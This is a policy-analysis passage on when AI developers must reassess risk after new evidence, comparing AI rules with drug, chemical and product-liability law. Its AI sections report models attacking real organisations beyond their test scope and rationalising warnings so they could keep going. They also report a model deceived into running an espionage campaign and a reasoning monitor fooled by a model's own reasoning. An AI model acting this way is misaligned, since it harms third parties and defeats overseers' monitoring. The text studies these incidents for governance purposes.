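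The trial also used models from mid-2025, so a developer cannot apply its result to Astra, which scored 56% on a virology troubleshooting test where OpenAI put the 80th percentile of experts at 31%. The trial does weaken the assumption that a model's high scores on written tests mean that a novice will succeed at the bench with its help. It therefore bears on the external validity of those tests, but it suggests lower risk.

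Under the Code, a finding that a model is safer than expected does not oblige a Signatory to update its Model Report, because it does not undermine the case for accepting the model's risk. OpenAI's card says that wet-lab studies "may ultimately change" its decision to treat Astra as High in biology. If a Signatory used such a study to justify removing a filter, any reassessment the change required would have to come before release. A trial of older models with only nine successes would be weak support for such a change.

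### Who gets access and who controls publication

Third parties can produce results only if they can test the models. METR's evaluation of Sol is an example of good access. OpenAI provided the final model, a version without its guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. According to its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had accepted the same terms for that earlier model.

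METR says that the review was meant to catch confidential information and did not change its conclusions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not rely on the evaluation as formal oversight. It argues that developers share more technical detail when they can check what will be released. That is a real benefit, but under this arrangement a reader of a reassuring report cannot know whether a worrying one would have been published.

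Measure 3.5 of the Code sets terms for evaluators who test a model after release. Besides free access, including to the model's reasoning where available, Signatories must:

- publish the criteria by which they choose evaluators;
- not train their models on the evaluators' tests without express permission;
- not retaliate against evaluators, by legal or technical means, for testing or publishing.

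Evaluators are protected from retaliation only if they follow the company's disclosure procedure and do not intentionally disrupt the service, misuse users' confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. The procedure can ordinarily delay publication by at most 30 business days.

The 30-day limit appears only in the Measure on monitoring after release. Appendix 3.5, which requires independent evaluations as part of a full risk assessment, requires evaluators to protect confidential information but doesn't limit how long a company may delay publication. Evaluators who test models before release, as METR does, therefore have weaker publication rights than those who test models after release. Two other passages help pre-release evaluators. The Code defines an independent evaluator as one free from the company's control in reaching its conclusions, "including through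 contractual safeguards", which is hard to reconcile with a contract that lets the company block publication of those conclusions. Measure 7.4 also requires the Model Report to include evaluators' reports where available, as far as confidentiality permits, while leaving the evaluators in control of publication.

A lack of outside results is not reassuring either. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that METR has limited capacity, so it may measure a model long after release or not at all.

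### Whether developers revise their system cards

A system card is the public document in which a developer describes a model's tests and safeguards. There is little evidence on whether developers revise cards after outside results, and the best example is OpenAI's card for Astra. Its change log has six entries for September 2026. In them, OpenAI clarifies the alignment tests and the passages on how the model reasons about being graded, corrects health scores that were wrong because of a misconfiguration, refers readers to newer versions of some tests, and adds appendices on other models and a new product. OpenAI was willing to edit the card, but it attributes none of the changes in the log to an outside evaluator.

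Outside findings about a model tend to appear somewhere other than its own card. When the UK institute found that Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions during a test with live internet access, OpenAI described the case in a separate post on third-party evaluations. New figures for an old model often appear in the next model's card, and OpenAI cautions that these may come from a later version of the old model and differ from those published at launch. Checking whether the conclusion about Sol still holds therefore means reading Sol's card, OpenAI's later posts and Astra's card.

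A developer may have reassessed its model even if the card is unchanged, because the update may appear only in the confidential Model Report. The card matters more in California and New York, where a developer that refers customers to a safety claim in it could be making a misleading statement if an outside test has contradicted that claim.

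## When a threat-intelligence or incident report calls for a reassessment

Threat-intelligence and incident reports describe what has already happened, whereas jailbreaks and evaluations show what a model could do under test conditions. This makes the reports the best evidence of who attacks, with what skill and how often. They are hard to generalise from, because each describes a few cases that somebody happened to notice.

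### What the reports contain and leave out

A threat-intelligence report usually describes a group of attackers, their targets and methods, and what the author did to stop them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publish such reports about misuse of their models. An incident report starts from the harm and works back to its causes, and the attacker may be a model.

Both kinds of report bear on a risk assessment under the EU Code. The European Commission's text lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of systemic risk, and a safety margin has to allow for changes in those sources. Suppose a developer assumes that few people can get past its filters because doing so takes skill. A report that one skilled person has done so and is selling access to hundreds of others would contradict that assumption, even if the filters were as strong as before.

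Threat-intelligence and incident reports rarely support a precise estimate of misuse, because a developer can describe only the misuse it noticed. If it bans 40 accounts in a year, the true total is 80 if its monitoring catches half of all such accounts and 400 if it catches a tenth. A rise in reported cases may mean more attacks or better detection. One malware catalogue attaches 37 group labels to *Countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, but that count alone does not show how many groups the company missed.

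Authors also withhold details, often for good reasons, such as protecting victims and not teaching other attackers, but this means outsiders cannot check the account. Authors also have a stake in what they report. A security firm sells protection against the threat it describes, and a developer that reports a foiled attack advertises its model's abilities and its own vigilance. Few reports estimate what the same attackers would have achieved without the model.

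### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) later described it as espionage carried out largely by Anthropic's own model, Claude. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had convinced Claude that it was running defensive tests for a security company. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work independently. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

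The 80 to 90% figure is relevant to the premise about scale. If people do only a tenth to a fifth of the work, the same team could in principle run five to ten times as many operations. This upper bound assumes that human labour was the bottleneck and that the model worked as well as the people it replaced. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude sometimes overstated its findings or invented results, so people had to check them. The figure also doesn't show how much the model added to the group's abilities, since a well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations with its usual tools.

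Some security researchers doubted the account when it appeared. They complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces that defenders normally compare with their own records.

Anthropic banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and added new filters, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*. Anthropic said the campaign was consistent with its own tests, which had shown cyber capabilities doubling in six months, but it was surprised by how quickly attackers had used them at scale. The campaign mostly confirmed what Anthropic believed about capability. It cast more doubt on the company's assumptions about safeguards, because a false story had been enough to get past them.

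No developer appears to have publicly attributed a change in its cyber risk conclusions to this campaign. That is a little surprising, because Anthropic warned that attackers could misuse other models of similar ability in the same way. A competitor that took the warning seriously would at least have tested whether the same kind of false story worked on its own model.

### Whether a report about a rival's model counts

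Under the Code, a serious incident or near miss can be grounds for updating a Model Report if it involved "the model or a similar model". A similar model is one that the Signatory can assume, from the public and private information it has, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies) and affordances (the tools and resources it can use). The definition includes other companies' models, even those too small to count as systemic-risk models.

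Because all three characteristics have to match, a company has some room to argue that a rival's model is different from its own. Public test scores make capabilities fairly easy to compare, but propensities are much harder. After a rival's model attacks somebody, a company might say that its own model would never behave that way and so is not similar. That argument is circular unless the company has tested its own model in a comparable situation, because the incident may be the first evidence anyone has of the propensity. It makes more sense to treat leading models with similar scores and tools as similar until a test shows otherwise. The word "assumed" in the definition fits that reading, though a company could defend a narrower one.

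The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Read literally, this covers almost every successful jailbreak, but a near miss calls for a reassessment only if it also undermines the developer's justification. One way to judge this is to ask what prevented the harm. The near miss supports the justification if the safeguard named in the Model Report prevented it, and counts against the justification if the attacker made a mistake or an outsider intervened.

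The rule for reassessing a framework uses the same terms but is stricter. Measure 1.3 gives the example of an incident that is likely to indicate that the risks from at least one of the company's own models are unacceptable. A rival's incident is therefore more likely to lead to an updated Model Report than to a framework assessment.

Reports about dissimilar models also matter, though less urgently. During a full risk assessment, Signatories must gather "model-independent information", meaning research and data that can inform the assessment of several models. The Code's suggested methods include reviewing historical incident data and incident databases, analysing the capabilities of other models on the market, and interviewing experts. A threat-intelligence report about a rival's customers is this kind of information. It informs the next full assessment, but it is not enough by itself to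 reopen a finished one.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not mention incidents at other companies, so under those laws a competitor's incident matters only if it bears on the developer's own framework or safety claims.

A company that reads "similar model" broadly doesn't have to begin with a full reassessment after each incident. It can first search its own records for the same problem, which may take very little time. This helps address the reasonable objections to a broad reading, which are that the first account of an incident is usually short and sometimes wrong, that a competitor cannot inspect the model involved, and that the number of incidents will grow with the number of developers.

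### How one disclosure led to another

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the search to OpenAI's disclosure.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
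| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its review and stops all cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies its evaluation partner and the three affected organisations |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 14 August | Anthropic raises its rating of misalignment risk |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR an independent one |
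| 31 August | Anthropic describes its changes to testing and training |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, models working on hacking exercises had attacked real organisations. The most serious case exposed login credentials and several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at a partner company that built the tests had left access open. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the attacks.

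Anthropic's review took one day to find incidents that the company had missed since April. Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is fair in the sense that no victim had complained. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar stressed that the review came two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and said it saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Meta and Google later confirmed that models had also breached outside companies during their tests, but the link to OpenAI's disclosure is clearest for Anthropic.

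OpenAI had earlier grounds to reassess its own models, and these didn't depend on a competitor publishing anything. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI staff traced the origins of the attack to an internal test on 7 May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, by the company's own account, OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. Under the Code, warnings like these would probably be near misses involving the developer's own model.

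OpenAI published its detailed account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 36 days after its first disclosure. The account attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The company's plan of action covers the security of its research systems, monitoring of its models' reasoning, alignment training and a central process for responding to incidents.

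The reported scale of the attack grew a great deal in those weeks. Early descriptions suggested one or two agents, but METR's investigators found that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Hugging Face's post-mortem had given a milder impression. Someone who worked on it told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

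The investigators needed unusual access to establish how many agents took part. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that two METR staff members and a Redwood Research employee spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. A competitor could not have done this. It could decide to search its own records without knowing the number of agents, but it needed that number to estimate the danger from agents that cooperate. A company that dismissed the July disclosure as one agent's misbehaviour should have reconsidered when the August reports appeared.

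### When the first explanation is wrong

On 30 July Anthropic judged that its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so they treated real systems as part of the exercise. If that is the whole explanation, the faulty assumption was that the test environment was sealed, and the company can correct it without reconsidering its view of how its models behave.

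The UK AI Security Institute reported an incident on 4 August that did not fit this explanation. Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own testing, but the institute had deliberately given it internet access. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed its own incidents partly to the models' reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI similarly concluded that the Hugging Face attack was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

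In September Anthropic published a longer analysis that corrected its July account and reported a fourth incident. While assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, staff had found a set of test runs that the original search missed. In one of them, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked real systems, and this had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that an initial scan picked out, and the search found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

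Anthropic also withdrew its claim about what the models had believed, which was based on their written reasoning. To test the claim, researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on.

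The same method undermined the most reassuring detail in the July account, that an internal research model had stopped its attack when it realised the target was real. Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism, but in most of the reruns the model continued the attack. A developer that treated the original run as evidence of good behaviour might have been relying on luck.

The cause of an incident determines how much of its risk assessment a company has to redo. An unsealed test environment affects only the tests that used it, while a model's tendency to explain away warnings affects every conclusion that relies on its good behaviour, including conclusions about models on sale. In simulated versions of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic cautions that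 these results may not carry over to real systems, because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch this behaviour and that the cyber filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. But a new monitor that reviews the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real. The analysis therefore weakened conclusions that relied on reviewing a model's reasoning much more than conclusions about customers misusing Fable 5.

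Public databases can still show an explanation after its author has abandoned it. An AI-generated entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, attributes the unauthorised access to misconfigured test environments. The entry, OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September, a day after Anthropic published its broader explanation. A competitor that checked only the database might conclude that inspecting its network settings was enough.

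Companies have to report serious incidents within days, so early explanations will often be wrong. The Code allows for this by requiring updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. A developer should likewise update its risk assessment as it learns more. Until it knows the cause, it should reexamine the premises that the least favorable plausible explanation would undermine, even if it expects a more favorable one to prove correct.

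### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic changed its published rating of alignment risk within weeks of finding the incidents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes Fable 5 as posing "very low alignment risk" and reports no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the fuller wording as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview".

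Anthropic identified its three incidents that same day. One of them involved Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5. Staff had presumably written the card before the review began, and nobody could have redone the assessment overnight. But from that day the company had strong evidence against its public rating, and it took three weeks to publish a new one.

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report covers the period to 15 July, before Anthropic knew of its incidents. The company took them into account anyway. This was the right decision, because otherwise it would have published a rating it already had reason to doubt.

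Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, repeats the new rating and attributes it to "increased uncertainty in light of recent incident disclosures" about model behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had lost confidence in its earlier estimate but did not claim to have measured a more dangerous model. On its automated behaviour tests, Mythos 5.1 did better than Mythos 5 and slightly worse than Opus 5. These disclosures may include OpenAI's as well as Anthropic's own. Either way, a competitor's report started the search that led to the new rating.

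Outsiders cannot easily tell how far the estimate moved, because the Code allows companies to express risk in words, and "very low" and "low" do not specify how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Anthropic still put Fable 5.1 on sale with the new rating. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company was not slowing development broadly.

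The reassessment changed a word, but Anthropic had also paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Before outside testers could resume, it asked them to isolate their test systems from the internet by default, state in every prompt which targets were off limits, and monitor runs as they happened. Under the Code, one expected outcome of a reassessment is stronger safeguards and an acceptable level of risk.

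The Code would also require more than a new rating in the next model's card. If a Signatory's justification for a model on sale relied on a "very low" alignment risk, the incidents materially undermined that justification, and the Signatory would have to give the AI Office an updated Model Report for that model. Only the AI Office, which has since questioned Anthropic, can tell whether the company updated the reports for Fable 5 and Opus 5.

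## How medicines, chemicals and product law enforce duties to follow new research

The law can require a company to respond to new research without specifying which research or how quickly. Medicines regulators, chemicals agencies and courts hearing product claims have long faced this problem, and the AI Office faces it now. They have made such duties enforceable in several ways, each of which depends on conditions that AI only partly meets.

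### Presuming that a company knows the science

Clarence Borel installed industrial insulation from 1936 until 1969, mostly in Texas. He knew that asbestos dust was bad for him, but he and his colleagues believed it dissolved in the lungs. He developed asbestosis, an irreversible lung disease, and then mesothelioma, a cancer. He died before his claim against the insulation manufacturers came to trial.

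In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), the liability of the asbestos insulation makers depended on what they should have known. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit set out what the medical literature contained while Borel was working.

| Year | Publication |
|---|---|
| 1924 | A British doctor describes asbestosis in a textile worker |
| 1934 | Reports of cases among US insulation workers |
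| 1938 | The US Public Health Service documents the risk in textile factories and urges precautions |
| 1945 | A survey of shipyard insulation workers finds three cases and calls the work relatively safe |
| 1947 | An industrial hygiene body suggests a limit for asbestos dust in the air |
| 1965 | A study of 1,522 insulation workers finds signs of asbestosis in almost half |

The 1945 survey, which a maker could have cited in its defence, could hardly have found asbestosis, because 95% of the workers in it had been in the trade for less than ten years and doctors usually cannot diagnose the disease until ten to twenty years after exposure begins. The survey report also warned that longer exposure would produce more cases. AI developers run the same risk when they rely on a reassuring study that was too small or too short to detect the danger.

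The court held the makers to the knowledge and skill of an expert. A maker must "keep abreast of scientific knowledge, discoveries, and advances" and is presumed to know what they reveal. It must also test its product, with effort proportionate to the danger, and may not simply wait for others to identify the risks. None of the makers had warned insulation workers or tested how its products affected them.

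The jury set the damages at $79,436, and the six makers still in the case had to pay the $58,534 that remained after earlier settlements. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict. Other workers then sued, and a Texas trial court tried to save time by treating *Borel* as having settled some of the issues in their cases. The Fifth Circuit reversed that order in *Hardy v. Johns-Manville Sales Corporation* in 1982, so claimants could not simply rely on the earlier verdict. Johns-Manville, the largest US asbestos company, filed for bankruptcy that August because of the claims it expected.

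### The German duty to watch a product after sale

Under *Borel*, a maker must warn of dangers that it knew or should have known about when it sold the product. Germany's Federal Court of Justice addressed what a maker must learn after the sale in two rulings of 17 March 1981 on fungicides for apple scab, a fungal disease. In one, a fruit grower had lost much of his 1974 harvest because the fungus had become resistant to a product on sale since 1971.

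German courts recognised duties after sale before 1981. Schwenzer (1987), in *Rückruf- und Warnpflichten des Warenherstellers*, describes a 1940 case about an importer of taxis with badly designed brakes. The importer could not have noticed the fault when it sold the cars, but it was liable for a later accident because customers' complaints had since revealed the problem. Its duty began once the danger became apparent. In 1981 the Federal Court added a duty to look for dangers, which requires makers to watch their products for unknown harmful properties and continuously follow scientific and technical progress in their field.

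The fruit grower lost because the maker could not have recognised the resistance in time. But courts and scholars now treat the duty to monitor products as separate from those on design, manufacture and instructions. Brenner's *Die Produktbeobachtungspflicht im digitalen Zeitalter* (2025) divides it into two parts. The passive part is to receive complaints and analyse them together, so that staff do not dismiss ten reports of one fault as ten unrelated cases. The active part is to search specialist journals, conferences, test reports and accident research. This search starts when the product goes on the market, even without a warning sign.

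Hager, a German legal scholar, explains that no general standard sets how much monitoring is enough, because that depends on the case. Later rulings have made the duty more specific, and two of them concern situations that AI developers also face.

The first case concerned a fatal accident on a motorcycle whose previous owner had fitted another company's fairing. A motoring club had shown the manufacturer's representatives a film of a motorcycle weaving at speed with a fairing fitted. They ran tests promptly, and the German distributor wrote to dealers and known riders the day before the accident, too late for this rider. In 1986 the Federal Court held that a manufacturer must monitor accessories commonly used with its product, and must test the leading ones if it has a concrete reason to suspect a danger. It sent the case back for further findings. A developer whose customers commonly connect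 its model to the same hacking tools is in a similar position, since the tools may make the model more dangerous than it was in the developer's tests.

The second ruling concerned a horse that injured itself on the steel bars at the top of its stable. Other makers had already abandoned that design. The court held that the company should have monitored its main competitors' products, found out why they had changed and altered its own. By this reasoning, a developer should ask why its competitors' filters block a class of attack that its own filters let through.

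### How far product law carries over to AI

The presumption of knowledge transfers well to AI. A company that can train a frontier model can understand a paper about it, and the presumption removes the defence that the relevant staff never saw the paper. It would be most useful in the United States, where neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to follow research on a model already on sale. However, neither Act lets private parties sue under it, so a victim would have to bring an ordinary claim for damages.

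Victims of an attacker who used AI models would find causation much harder to prove than asbestos workers did. Mesothelioma is strong evidence of asbestos exposure, and researchers could examine more than a thousand exposed workers, but they have no comparable group of people who tried to make weapons with a model's help. The *Borel* jury faced one similar difficulty because nobody could know which maker's dust had caused the disease, and the six makers became jointly liable for the whole sum. Victims of an attacker who had used three models could also argue for joint liability, but they would first have to show that the models made a difference.

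The remedy also has to change for frontier AI. Schwenzer argued that if nobody could have known of a danger when the product was sold, the maker owes its customers a warning but not a recall. Warnings work when the user is the person at risk. If the user is the attacker, a warning about a weakness in the filters helps the attack, so the developer has to fix the weakness or restrict access.

Developers that host their own models can do this far more easily than a manufacturer can. Brenner explains that manufacturers have traditionally lost control of a product once they sell it, which limits what the law can require of them. A developer can change a hosted model for every customer on the same day, so courts can reasonably expect more of it. A developer that has published its model's weights has almost as little control over the model as the fungicide maker had over its product after sale.

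The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes account of the control a maker keeps over a product after release. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A maker can still argue that science could not have revealed the defect, but the relevant period now includes the time the product remained within its control. A maker can also normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on the market, but not if the defect is due to a missing safety update that was within its control. Its liability is not reduced because a third party, such as an attacker, also contributed to the harm. The directive compensates only individuals, for losses such as injury and property damage, so it does not cover a model that has become dangerous but has not yet caused harm.

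### Defining what counts as new information

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the text of every prescription drug's label, and a company normally needs its permission to change it. But a company may add or strengthen a warning as soon as it files the change, without waiting for approval, if the warning reflects "newly acquired information".

In 2008 the FDA defined "newly acquired information" as data, analyses or other information that the agency has not already received, including reports of side effects and "new analyses of previously submitted data". The information must reveal a risk that is more severe, more frequent or of a different type than those the company had previously reported. Under a separate rule, a company must add a warning to a drug's label as soon as there is reasonable evidence of a causal association between the drug and a serious hazard, without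 waiting for proof.

The diabetes drug Avandia shows why analyses of old data belong in the definition. In 2007 two researchers combined the results of 42 trials, few of which could have revealed much alone, and estimated that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The FDA required its strongest type of warning that year and restricted the drug in 2010. It lifted most of the restrictions in 2013, after a re-examination of a large trial did not confirm the danger. The maker, GlaxoSmithKline, pleaded guilty in 2012 to failing to report some Avandia safety data to the FDA, and its penalty did not depend on whether the drug was as dangerous as the 2007 analysis had suggested.

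#### *Wyeth v. Levine*

In 2000, Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, received an injection of Wyeth's anti-nausea drug Phenergan for a migraine. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors amputated her forearm. The label warned of this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. A jury awarded her $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for her earlier settlement with the clinic.

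Wyeth argued that it could not have complied with both Vermont law, which required a stronger warning, and federal law, under which the FDA had approved the existing one. The US Supreme Court rejected this in 2009 by six votes to three, holding that the company could have strengthened the warning under the safety exception and remained responsible for its label at all times. At least 20 earlier amputations had occurred after injections of Phenergan, and Wyeth had known of the first since 1967. The Court reasoned that the company could have analysed the cases as they accumulated and acted. Wyeth would have had a defence only with "clear evidence" that the FDA would have refused the change.

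#### *Merck v. Albrecht*

The next dispute was over what counts as clear evidence. More than 500 people claimed Merck's osteoporosis drug Fosamax had caused their thigh bones to break and that Merck should have warned them. Merck had proposed a warning, which the FDA rejected in 2009. But the proposal referred to "stress fractures", a milder injury, and the claimants said the agency had objected only to the wording.

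In 2019 the Supreme Court held that a company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning, and that the FDA then told the company it would not approve that warning. A judge, not a jury, decides whether the company has shown this. The Court sent the case back, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court again ruled that the claims could go ahead. Under this test, a company that gives the regulator an incomplete account cannot later rely on the regulator's refusal.

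The definition has also protected drug makers. Federal appeals courts rejected claims about the antidepressant Lexapro in 2015 and the blood thinner Eliquis in 2019 because the claimants had not identified information that was new under the FDA's definition. A defined trigger lets a company show that it had no duty to act, which is very hard to show under a duty to respond to "relevant developments".

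#### An AI definition without a licence

The AI Office could adapt most of this definition. Information would count as new if it revealed a type of danger that the last Model Report had not covered, or showed that a danger was more severe or more frequent than the report had allowed for. If the report allowed for four general jailbreaks a year, the discovery of a fifth within a year would count as new information.

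For frontier AI, including new analyses of old data would matter at least as much as it does for drugs. Anthropic had to withdraw its first explanation of its models' attacks on real organisations after it replayed the transcripts. METR's time horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol also depended on how METR counted cheating. The EU Code covers such cases only through its general wording about a materially inaccurate assessment.

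The comparison with drugs is limited because no regulator approves an AI model or its system card. The safety exception exists because drug companies need a regulator's permission to amend an approved label. An AI developer can change its filters and public claims at any time, so it cannot argue, as Wyeth did, that the law prevented it from doing so. But the AI Office also has no licence to amend. It must open a case to demand corrective measures, whereas the FDA can order changes to an approved label under a power Congress gave it in 2007.

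Drug makers and AI developers also have different evidence to act on. Twenty amputations after the same injection are good evidence of a causal association. For the gravest AI risks, developers must act before there is a first case, based on test scores and jailbreaks. If the AI Office copied the drug rule word for word and waited for evidence that a model had caused harm, reassessment would come too late.

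### Searching the literature every week

The EU requires drug companies to routinely follow research on their medicines. The European Medicines Agency's guidelines on drug safety tell companies to search widely used reference databases, such as Medline and Embase, at least once a week for reports of suspected side effects. Companies must also monitor local journals in the countries where they sell the drug. They have 15 days to report a serious case and 90 days to report a non-serious case in the EU.

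An inspector can check compliance with this duty without assessing the science, by asking for the record of a given week's search. Companies may hire a contractor to do the searching but remain responsible for it.

Since 2015 the agency has itself searched the literature on about 400 groups of active substances, mostly ones found in many companies' products, and entered the cases it finds in the EU's side-effect database. This saves dozens of companies from reading the same article and reporting the same patient.

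This would be the easiest of the medicines rules to copy. Searching costs little, and a weekly log would settle most arguments about when a developer became aware of a paper. The main obstacle is that no database covers AI safety research as Medline covers medicine. A jailbreak may first appear on a forum or in a conference talk, so the AI Office would have to name the sources to search and revise the list as researchers moved elsewhere. It could also run a shared search and send the results to every provider, so that none could claim not to have known of those findings.

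A search log proves only that a company searched, and the company could still dismiss every relevant paper it found. The log therefore has to link to a record of what staff decided about each paper.

### Reporting what the company itself has learned

The most worrying evidence about a product is often unpublished and in the maker's own files. Section 8(e) of the US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 requires a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical to "immediately inform" the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if it obtains information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. The company need not report the information if it actually knows that the EPA has already been adequately informed.

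The threshold is deliberately low, since the information only has to reasonably support the conclusion. EPA guidance defines the vaguer terms. "Immediately" now means within 30 calendar days in most cases, and a company has obtained information once any officer or employee capable of appreciating its significance has it. The EU Code leaves open whose awareness counts. The EPA's test would suit it well, because the company's deadline would then start running once a research engineer had a paper and understood it.

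Many companies had not complied, so in 1991 the EPA offered them reduced penalties, capped at $1 million per company, if they searched their old files and handed over what they should have reported. It received more than 10,000 studies and reports. The offer worked because companies knew that the same papers might otherwise come out in an inspection or a lawsuit.

Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont on behalf of a West Virginia farmer whose cattle had died, obtained company documents about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, and sent them to the EPA in 2001. In 2004 the agency accused DuPont of withholding information for more than two decades. It said the company had known since 1981 that PFOA could pass from a pregnant worker to her fetus. It also said that by 1991 DuPont had found PFOA in local drinking water above the level its own guidelines treated as safe.

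DuPont settled in December 2005 without admitting liability. It paid a $10.25 million penalty, the largest the EPA had obtained in an administrative case up to that time, and agreed to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. This was a small sum for a company of DuPont's size. In 2006 eight companies agreed with the EPA to work towards eliminating PFOA by 2015. A panel of scientists, set up under a local class-action settlement, later found probable links between PFOA and six diseases, including two cancers. In 2017 DuPont and its former subsidiary Chemours paid about $671 million to settle about 3,550 claims.

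A reporting duty like this would suit AI better than most of the other legal mechanisms. Developers hold results from paid jailbreak programmes, internal tests and contracted evaluations, many of them under non-disclosure agreements. Under the Code, the AI Office learns of such a finding only through an updated Model Report, after the company has decided that the finding undermines its justification. Under a rule like section 8(e), the regulator would receive the finding first and could compare it with those from other companies. The wider reporting rule that New York dropped from its 2025 bill would have come close to this.

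"Substantial risk" would be harder to apply to AI. A toxicologist can compare the PFOA in a water supply with a guideline, as DuPont's staff did. The danger from a jailbreak depends on who uses it and what else they need, so two careful companies could disagree about whether to report the same one. Rules would have to name measurable results, such as a developer reproducing a universal jailbreak for biological questions. They would also have to protect the reports, because a regulator's file of working jailbreaks would be a target for theft.

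Reporting does not in itself require a company to reassess anything. It gives a regulator the means to ask why the company has not.

### Replacing "without undue delay" with a number of months

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, requires companies to register the substances they make or import and to submit a dossier on the risks. Under Article 22, they must update the dossier on their own initiative and "without undue delay" when, among other things, new knowledge of the risks leads to changes in the safety data sheet or the chemical safety report. The duty covers knowledge of which the company "may reasonably be expected to have become aware", so the presumption of knowledge is in the regulation itself.

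For years this wording had little effect. The European Commission's 2018 review of REACH identified the failure to update dossiers as a serious weakness, and companies had never updated about two thirds of them. Before a national authority could act, it had to argue about how much delay was undue.

In October 2020 the Commission adopted Implementing Regulation 2020/1435, which set fixed deadlines for meeting the duty but did not change the duty itself. The deadlines have applied since December 2020.

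| What has changed | Time to update the dossier |
|---|---|
| The company's details, the quantity it makes or the uses it has identified | 3 months |
| Knowledge of the risks | 6 months from when the company knew or should have known |
| The substance's hazard classification, if the company changes it on its own initiative | 6 months from the decision |
| The chemical safety report needs revising | 12 months |

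The periods differ because changing an address takes less time than revising a safety report. The old wording did not distinguish between the two.

It is hard to establish whether companies now update their dossiers more promptly. A dossier does not show when its owner learned of a study, so an authority can measure the delay only by inspecting the company. The European Chemicals Agency receives the dossiers, but only national authorities can fine companies for late updates. In 2025 the Commission was considering a ten-year limit on the validity of registrations as part of a wider revision of REACH, which suggests that the deadlines alone had not kept dossiers current.

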